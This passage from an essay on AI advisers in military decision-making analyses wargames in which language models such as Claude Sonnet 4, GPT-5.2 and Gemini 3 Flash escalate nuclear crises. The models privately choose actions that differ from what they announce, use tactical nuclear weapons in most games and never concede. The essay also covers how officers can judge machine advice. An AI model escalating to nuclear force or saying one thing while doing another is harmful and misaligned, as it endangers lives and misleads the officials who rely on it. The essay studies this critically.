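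In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, announced what it intended to do, and then privately chose its actual action, which could differ from the announced one. Both sides acted at the same time. The models chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and saw verbal descriptions of them without Payne's numerical scores. To represent accidents, the program occasionally replaced a nuclear-level action with a more violent one, and only the side responsible knew that the change was not deliberate. This captures only one kind of fog of war, because the accidents always made things worse, whereas much of what Clausewitz called friction just delays armies.

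| Model | Games won | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% of games | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 of 12 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4 of 12 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 7% |

The last two columns include the games that models played against copies of themselves. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of all games. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. After one side took an action at the nuclear level, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

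### Victory at any cost?

Some of this looks like the danger that Wiener described, in which a machine wins on points but loses everything else. The game's rules explain much of it. Each turn, the side that escalates further gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough territorial lead wins the game. Deaths don't affect the result. If both sides choose all-out nuclear war in the same turn, the game ends in mutual destruction, but a player who launches alone can win, even though a real victim would fire back.

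Such a game rewards escalation, so a model that plays it competently to win will escalate. The models did so readily, which should worry anyone planning to connect one to a badly designed simulator. But the results can't show that the same model would recommend nuclear strikes to a president who cared about his own cities.

The models also behaved in ways that are hard to explain as pure pursuit of victory. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline against other models, largely because it held back while they escalated. In one of those games it described its objective as recovering lost territory "while avoiding a spiral into actual nuclear employment". When it played a copy of itself in a crisis over an alliance, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. One side slowly lost ground and was the loser under the rules, but both populations survived.

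Claude Sonnet 4 never chose all-out nuclear war, even when it was losing. Gemini 3 Flash chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice. Payne attributes both cases to the accident rule in his main text, though some of his footnotes describe them as the model's own choices. Even in the main text's more detailed account, GPT-5.2 had chosen the step just below all-out war in one game and a large nuclear campaign in the other.

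In 329 turns, no model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. This is partly because the rules discourage concessions. But in 1962 President Kennedy helped to end the Cuban missile crisis by privately agreeing to remove American missiles from Turkey. A staff that relied on these models for its list of options might never have seen that option.

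Payne's ranking of the models changes if nuclear use counts heavily enough against them. If a model earns one point for each win and loses a fixed penalty for each game in which it uses tactical nuclear weapons, Claude Sonnet 4 stays ahead of GPT-5.2 only while the penalty is below about 0.8 points. Most governments would surely set it higher, which would make Claude Sonnet 4, the best player under the rules, a worse adviser than GPT-5.2. Neither would be a good adviser, since even GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline.

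### Did the models foresee anything?

Payne's games show how well the models predicted one another. In games without a deadline, Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts were off by an average of 85 points on a scale that runs from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2's were off by 97 and Gemini 3 Flash's by 149. No people played, so the games can't show whether the models foresaw anything people would have missed.

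Payne considers the models generally accurate, but how serious an 85-point error is depends on where it falls on the scale. Near the top, it is less than the gap between a strategic nuclear threat (850) and a final nuclear warning (950). Near the bottom, it is more than the gap between returning to the start line (0) and major conventional operations (80).

The forecasts also failed when they mattered most. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 was close to victory with two turns left. It flagged that its opponent, GPT-5.2, had not followed through on a nuclear threat but might do so out of desperation. It predicted a nuclear demonstration at most. GPT-5.2 went much further, threatening a strategic nuclear attack, and won. Gemini 3 Flash made a similar mistake in two other games. It flagged that GPT-5.2's earlier bluffs might conceal a real strike, but still predicted something milder.

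People make the same mistake when they learn how an opponent usually behaves and assume he will keep behaving that way after his situation changes. The models' written reasoning was often perceptive, which makes the failure more troubling for an officer who reads it, because the same document could contain a clear warning of the danger and a forecast that did not account for it.

The strongest evidence of machine foresight still comes from forecasting tournaments, because forecasts can eventually be compared with what happened. A wargame provides no real outcome against which to check advice. If a model recommends a blockade and nine out of ten experts reject it, the model may have predicted the consequences better than they did, or it may have misinterpreted the situation. Playing the game out would only show how a blockade fares under the game's rules, the umpire's decisions and the simulated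 enemy's responses.

### Deadlines, prompts and newer models

GPT-5.2 won none of its four games without a deadline and six of its eight with one. Payne concludes that a model which seems restrained in one setting may be dangerously aggressive in another. With so few games, however, a contrast at least this large would turn up by chance about 6% of the time if deadlines made no difference and the games were independent. The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, as Payne acknowledges, so the deadline may not be the whole cause.

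Smaller details of the wording had visible effects. One scenario included a line warning the rising power that its opportunity might not come again, and Claude Sonnet 4 cited that line as a reason to press its advantage at once. In the wargame that Lamparth and colleagues ran, the simulated teams' aggressiveness depended on whether the researchers asked the model for a discussion among the players or only for the team's decision. A staff officer who types "we have until dawn" may therefore get more violent options than one who leaves it out, without realising that the phrase affected them.

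Sensitivity to instructions can also be useful. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reused the wargame from an earlier study and found that two simple changes, which users could make without technical skill, substantially reduced escalation throughout the game. Language models are therefore not bound to recommend war, but the calmer advice isn't necessarily right. A model's advice can be too cautious, as GPT-5.2's was by the standards of Payne's game, and that might weaken a government's attempt to deter an attack. Somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the instructions then become part of the objective the model is given.

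It is hard to know how much of this applies to the models staffs are using in late 2026. The models in both of the 2024 studies are long out of date. Payne's study used newer models, but he expected successors to overtake them soon, and OpenAI had already moved from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 by June. Better reasoning might help a model detect when an opponent's situation has changed, but it might equally help the model find the winning move in a game that rewards escalation.

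Some habits of play may carry over from one generation of models to the next. In an earlier study, Payne and a colleague had language models play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose every round whether to cooperate or betray the other. Over nearly 32,000 decisions, they found Google's models ruthless, OpenAI's cooperative and Anthropic's flexible. Payne saw striking parallels in his nuclear crisis games, although those used newer models. In these games, each model also kept its distinctive style whether it played the cautious president or the unpredictable premier. Payne takes this as evidence that the Cold War setting did not dictate the results. The finding is less welcome for the Air Force, because it suggests that a persona may change what a model writes about itself more than how it plays.

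Developers can change such tendencies in training, though, and a military system may add its own instructions and data. An armed force that wants to know how its planning software behaves in a crisis would have to test that software itself, with the prompts its officers use, and retest it after each update.

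## How an officer can tell whether surprising advice is right

Even well-tested planning software will sometimes recommend something that nobody on the staff would have considered. If the software predicts consequences that the officer misses, she can't confirm its advice by thinking the problem through, because she will reach a different answer. A bad recommendation would look much the same to her. Commentators who knew Go very well suspected that AlphaGo's move 37 was a mistake, and they would have reacted the same way if it had been one.

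In an air combat example from War on the Rocks, an uncrewed aircraft flying alongside a fighter may save the pilot's life by distracting an opponent, but the same software may also cause a collision with a friendly aircraft. The article argues against guidance that treats unexpected behaviour as incorrect by default, which would be better than treating it all as correct but would lose the good surprises along with the bad ones.

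An officer can sometimes check a plan that she could never have found herself. Naval officers had preferred small convoys, but they could examine each step of Blackett's argument for larger ones. AlphaGo gave no argument for Move 37, so people had to play on to find out whether it was good. Most campaign plans are in between, since a staff can check the fuel and the distances but not how the enemy will respond.

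### What one disagreement is worth

Suppose again that the officer is right 70% of the time and the machine 80% of the time, with independent errors. She must choose between striking and holding fire, and each option is equally likely to be right. The machine is right and the officer wrong in 24% of cases, and the two disagree in 38%, so the machine is right in 0.24 / 0.38, or about 63%, of their disagreements. If striking wrongly is as bad as wrongly holding fire, she should follow the machine's advice when they disagree.

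In war, striking wrongly and holding wrongly seldom do equal harm. If the machine recommends a strike and the officer would hold, striking has a 37% chance of being wrong and holding has a 63% chance. Holding is still the better choice if a wrong strike does more than 0.63 / 0.37, or about 1.7, times as much harm as wrongly holding. A strike on a truck beside a clinic could easily exceed that ratio if the truck will be back tomorrow. The officer can therefore reasonably refuse the machine's advice even if she believes it is a better judge than she is. If she wants to strike and the machine recommends holding, the same difference in harm gives her an extra reason to follow it. An officer who overrides the software only when it recommends force may therefore be weighing the two mistakes correctly, even if she looks biased against machines.

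The result also depends on how often a strike is warranted. Suppose only one such target in ten should be struck, and she and the machine are each as accurate as before, whether or not a strike is warranted. Then, when the machine recommends a strike and she disagrees, the machine is right only 16% of the time.

### How long a track record takes

These sums assume that the officer knows how often she and the machine are right. Finding out can take a great many decisions. Suppose a machine picks the better of two options 60% of the time, when tossing a coin would do so 50% of the time. With the usual two-sided 5% test and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of decisions needed is roughly

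n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194.

The 1.96 limits the risk of mistaking luck for skill, and the 0.84 limits the risk of missing real skill. A bigger advantage takes fewer decisions to detect, so about 20 are enough to show that a machine that is right 80% of the time is better than a coin toss. Showing that it is better than an officer who is right 70% of the time takes about 290, because only the decisions on which they disagree show which is better.

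At the rate claimed for Maven, software could generate 194 targeting recommendations in 12 minutes, but people would need far longer to find out which were right. At one comparable crisis a year, a president would need 194 years to face that many, and the software would be replaced many times before then.

A commander only has to choose the better bet, so she doesn't need a scientist's standard of proof. But she can't learn much about an adviser from a short record. For example, she might think her adviser is equally likely to be one that is right 60% of the time or one that is right 50% of the time. Seven good recommendations out of ten would raise the chance that it is the more accurate kind from 50% to only about 65%.

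When similar decisions recur, an armed force can keep a record of a machine's performance and extend its trust as the record grows. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) describes one attempt. The command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that people check the agents' work daily and retrain them where necessary. The command gradually lets agents do more on their own as they prove reliable, but for now a human is still involved in all their work. This approach suits network defence, which produces similar tasks every day. Even there, if an agent misses a well-hidden intruder, the error won't appear in its record until somebody finds the intruder.

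### Explanations

When a machine has no track record, an officer will naturally ask why it gave its advice. Explanations affect what people do. In the Israeli experiments, more detailed information removed the preference for human intelligence. But that finding is about how readily people approved strikes, and an explanation is useful only if it makes them more likely to approve the right ones.

For *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal, Tongshuang Wu and colleagues asked people to judge whether reviews were positive or negative and to answer law-school admission questions, with help from an AI about as accurate as the participants. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

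Fluent explanations can leave an officer worse off even if they lead her to accept more good advice. Suppose she receives 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. Without explanations, she accepts 56 of the right ones and 8 of the wrong ones. With fluent explanations, she accepts 72 right ones and 18 wrong ones. That is 16 more right ones and 10 more wrong ones, so the explanations leave her worse off if accepting a wrong recommendation does more than 1.6 times as much harm as accepting a right one does good.

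Language models make this problem worse, because they can produce a fluent argument for almost anything. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate. Thom Hawkins, who works on AI for the US Army, writes for the Modern War Institute that the person using such software rarely has enough expertise to audit its output, and that faster decision cycles leave commanders less time to understand its logic.

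An explanation is most useful when it contains a claim that the officer can check without relying on the machine. She can check "The enemy brigade has no fuel for a counter-attack" by having someone photograph the depot, but she can't check "The enemy has lost the will to fight" that way. She can also ask what would change the machine's ranking of the plans. In the island example, with a penalty of 400 for a wider war, plan B beats plan C only while B's chance of causing one is below 8.5%. The officer can then ask her regional specialists whether they think the chance is that low, which is a much easier question than whether B is a brilliant plan.

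### Stated confidence

Software can also give a confidence level with each recommendation. This helps if the confidence is calibrated, meaning that recommendations given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Suppose the machine that is right 80% of the time gives high confidence in half of all cases and low confidence in the other half, and is right 95% of the time when its confidence is high and 65% of the time when it is low. When it disagrees with the officer who is right 70% of the time, it is right in 89% of the high-confidence cases but only 44% of the low-confidence ones. If wrongly following the machine and wrongly rejecting it would be equally harmful, she should follow it when its confidence is high and keep her own answer when it is low.

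But an officer can tell whether a machine is calibrated only by comparing its stated confidence with results, so she still needs a track record. A machine may also be calibrated on ordinary cases and badly wrong on unusual ones, as AlphaGo was in the game it lost to Lee Sedol.

Forecasting tournaments can partly test a system's strategic advice. An armed force can enter its system in one, or ask it hundreds of its own questions about ports, elections and ceasefires, and score the system's probabilities once the outcomes are known. If the system is well calibrated on those questions, a staff has reason to take seriously its estimate of how likely a neighbour is to close its airspace. The scores are much weaker evidence about the system's confidence in a whole plan, which also depends on conditional forecasts.

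### Rehearsal

Exercises can test a machine's advice on decisions that a real war does not supply. According to Military Times' *‘Let the AI do it’* (2026), Frank Kendall, Secretary of the Air Force from 2021 to 2025, would let AI decide whom to kill once it does so better than a person, but added, "you got to be confident of that." He wants the Air Force to verify that a tool does what its designers intended and to give operators many chances to practise with it. He thinks the machine should have to beat people at their best, not just when they are tired.

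Kendall also proposes using simulations to monitor operators, including whether their interventions are necessary. Suppose an exercise contains 200 yes-or-no recommendations, 20 of them wrong. An officer overrides 30, of which 12 are wrong and 18 are right. She has caught 60% of the machine's errors but lowered the number of correct decisions from 180 to 174. Her overrides help only if the errors she caught would have been, on average, more than 1.5 times as harmful as the ones she introduced. Most officers have never seen such figures for their own overrides, so they can't know whether their dislike of a recommendation is a good reason to override it.

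Exercises work best when they resemble the real task and everyone can agree on the result. Kendall gives the example of a rifle range with pop-up targets, where a computer can record every shot. He also flew in an F-16 under AI control in a mock dogfight and judged the AI as good as the experienced pilot in the other aircraft. He makes the same case for the Air Force's planned uncrewed wingmen in *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026). Balis and O'Neill mention a research programme by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that tries to measure objectively how much pilots trust AI in a dogfight. Researchers could compare those measurements with how well the AI flies to tell whether the trust is calibrated.

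A simulated crisis can produce many decisions, but nobody knows which ones are right. Losey reports that in November 2025 the Air Force asked industry for wargames in which AI agents represent "every entity" and react on their own. A staff could then play a crisis 194 times in an afternoon, but if the simulated enemy is unrealistic, the staff will only become more confident in the wrong answer.

An examiner can test a language model on past crises, whose outcomes are known, but the model's training data probably includes how the famous ones ended. Asked about Cuba in 1962, the model may recommend a blockade because Kennedy chose one. The examiner could disguise the names or use recent classified cases that can't be in the training data. Even then, if the model recommends something other than what people chose, nobody knows how that would have turned out.

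### Second opinions

An independent second opinion can change the odds considerably. In the earlier example, the officer would hold, the machine recommends a strike, and the machine has a 63% chance of being right. If a second machine, also right 80% of the time and with independent errors, recommends a strike too, the chance that the first machine is right rises to about 87%. If the second machine recommends holding, that chance falls to 30%. But if the second machine always gives the same answer as the first, the chance stays at 63%.

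Two language models are unlikely to be fully independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. A headquarters that wants an independent second opinion should therefore vary the data and the method as well as the supplier. For example, it could compare a language model's advice with the results of a physical simulation, or compare both with the judgment of an analyst who has her own sources.

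The West Point results suggest that it also matters who gives an opinion first. A staff officer who reads the machine's plan before giving his own view may simply repeat it.

Human experts are good at catching ordinary errors in a machine's plan, such as choosing a missile that can't be guided through cloud, but they tend to reject brilliant ideas as well as bad ones. If three generals all think a plan is mad, that is strong evidence against it when machines often propose mad plans, but weaker evidence when the machine has been right before despite similar objections. The generals' reasons are more useful than their verdicts because the commander can check a specific objection, such as that the plan depends on a bridge that no longer exists.

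Armed forces may also soon lose some of the people who could give a second opinion. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* argues that AI could make headquarters smaller and easier to hide, but warns that cutting too much human expertise would make them less resilient. It proposes shrinking the part of a staff that produces information and largely keeping the part that coordinates it and is accountable for it. The remaining staff could discuss the machine's picture of the battlefield with the commander, but might be unable to produce a different one.

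### When people and machines decide together

All these remedies assume that a person who reviews a machine's advice can improve on it. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone tested this assumption in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) by pooling 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses came mainly in tasks that involved choosing between options. Results were better for creating content, such as text, though far fewer experiments had tested that. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

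In one of the experiments, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds from photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. The two together tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI to begin with, perhaps because people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust themselves.

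A small change to the officer's example shows why that skill is valuable. Suppose she feels sure in half her cases and unsure in the other half, and follows the machine only when unsure. If she is right 90% of the time when sure and 50% when unsure, she and the machine together are right 85% of the time, compared with 80% for the machine alone. If she is right 70% of the time whether or not she feels sure, they are right only 75% of the time, and she would do better to follow the machine every time. Kahneman and Klein found that people can feel just as sure when they lack skill as when they have it.

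The systems in those experiments are now old, but the problem remains with better AI. A better system is more likely to outperform the officer, and Vaccaro and her co-authors found that when the AI was better than the person, the two together did worse on average than the AI alone.

Newer evidence suggests that how an organisation divides the work matters. In a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening with about 106,000 women, AI scored each X-ray, sent those with low scores to one radiologist and those with high scores to two, and marked suspicious areas. Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that this method found 29% more cancers than the standard two readings of every X-ray and cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, with hardly any more false alarms. The trial did not test the AI alone, so it doesn't show that the radiologists improved on the AI. But the results suggest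 that a targeting cell could gain by using software to decide which cases a second person should check, rather than giving every case the same 20 seconds.

In 2024, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues ran a military test in Australia, which they report in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*. Participants in simulated battlefield scenes chose whether to shoot, with or without software that labelled what was on the screen. The labels made no significant difference to their choices, at least in simple situations where people felt confident in what they saw for themselves. That is reassuring about over-reliance, but it also means the labels didn't help. Advice can help most when people can't see the answer for themselves, which is also when they are least able to check it.

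### Training, and what airmen heard in September 2026

The US Air Force's plans for AI depend on winning its people's trust. *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) reported that making leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents would require new doctrine, training and permissions. Air Force Materiel Command, which develops and buys the service's equipment, issued a plan dated 1 September 2026 that provides for certification programmes, according to ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan*. The command must first spend about six months listing its data, its uses of AI and the gaps in its workers' skills. The command's strategy and plan also call for measures of how trustworthy data and models are.

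Some of the most confident statements came from industry. *‘It’s not science fiction’* (Barrett, 2026) covers a panel at the Air, Space and Cyber Conference, where Michael Hiatt of the defence company Epirus talked about shooting down swarms of drones. He said that an airman with only seconds to act must already trust the weapon, and that building this trust takes work beforehand. He expects people to begin inside the decision loop, and eventually to start it and then step outside. Epirus sells such defences, so it has an interest in that outcome. Still, his example is a favourable case for building trust, because testers can measure how often a weapon stops a drone.

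Comfort and calibrated trust are different goals. Airmen could become comfortable with a poor tool by using it repeatedly, particularly if nobody tells them when it was wrong. The measures in the Materiel Command's plan would help operators most if they included the error rate for each task and the conditions under which it rises.

General education about AI helps less. An Air Force team of about 100 people was preparing training in spring 2026 to bring everyone to a "baseline of AI literacy", according to Military Times' *Air Force experimenting with using AI for promotion boards* (2026). Such a course could teach airmen that language models invent sources, but not when a particular planning tool fails. Horowitz and Kahn's survey suggests that a little knowledge may even increase over-reliance. Officers probably learn more from using the tool on realistic problems, some with planted errors,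 and seeing their results the same day.

Officers also need practice without the tool. Wanda Jones-Heath, the Air Force department's chief cyber adviser, said in October that operators must keep the skills to do their jobs without AI, MeriTalk's *DAF Cyber Adviser* reports. Evidence from medicine supports her concern. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who had begun to use AI to find growths during colonoscopies. Before the AI arrived, the doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients. Afterward, when they worked without it, they found growths in 22.4%. Other changes at the clinics may explain part of the fall. An officer whose own accuracy drops, say from 70% to 60%, also becomes worse at checking the machine's advice.

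### Checking strategic advice piece by piece

Track records, tested confidence levels, realistic rehearsal and training with quick feedback all need many similar decisions with known results, so they work well for identifying vehicles, pairing weapons with targets, and repetitive parts of campaign planning such as fuel and repairs. For a choice like whether to blockade a port, an officer has to rely mainly on explanations with checkable claims and on independent opinions about the plan's assumptions. Either may reveal that a surprising strategy is bad, but neither can establish that it is the best one.

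Pfaff suggests asking whether the staff and its software together fit their environment, rather than whether the machine is reliable. In each round of planning and fighting, commanders would ask whether the system detected what mattered, whether its explanations were plausible, and whether it revised them in response to feedback. He compares the staff and its software to a predator, which only has to catch enough prey to survive. That standard suits a long campaign, where a staff can correct its mistakes, but it is less reassuring in a nuclear crisis, where a government may not survive a single failure.

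Even a single large decision usually implies smaller predictions that the staff can check early. If the machine recommends a blockade because the enemy will run short of fuel within a month, the staff can write down what it should see after ten days, such as fewer patrols and ships waiting in harbour. If the patrols continue, the commander has evidence against the plan while she can still change it. The staff has to write these signs down before it acts, because afterwards people can find a way to fit almost any event to the plan.

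She can also ask for a version of the plan that starts small and that she can stop. If the machine is wrong, inspecting a few ships first does less harm than a full blockade, so she needs less confidence in its advice before trying it. This will not work for every plan. A surprise attack, for example, cannot start small, because the first step would give the enemy time to prepare. She also has the least evidence for plans that cannot be tested this way, and the most to lose if they fail.
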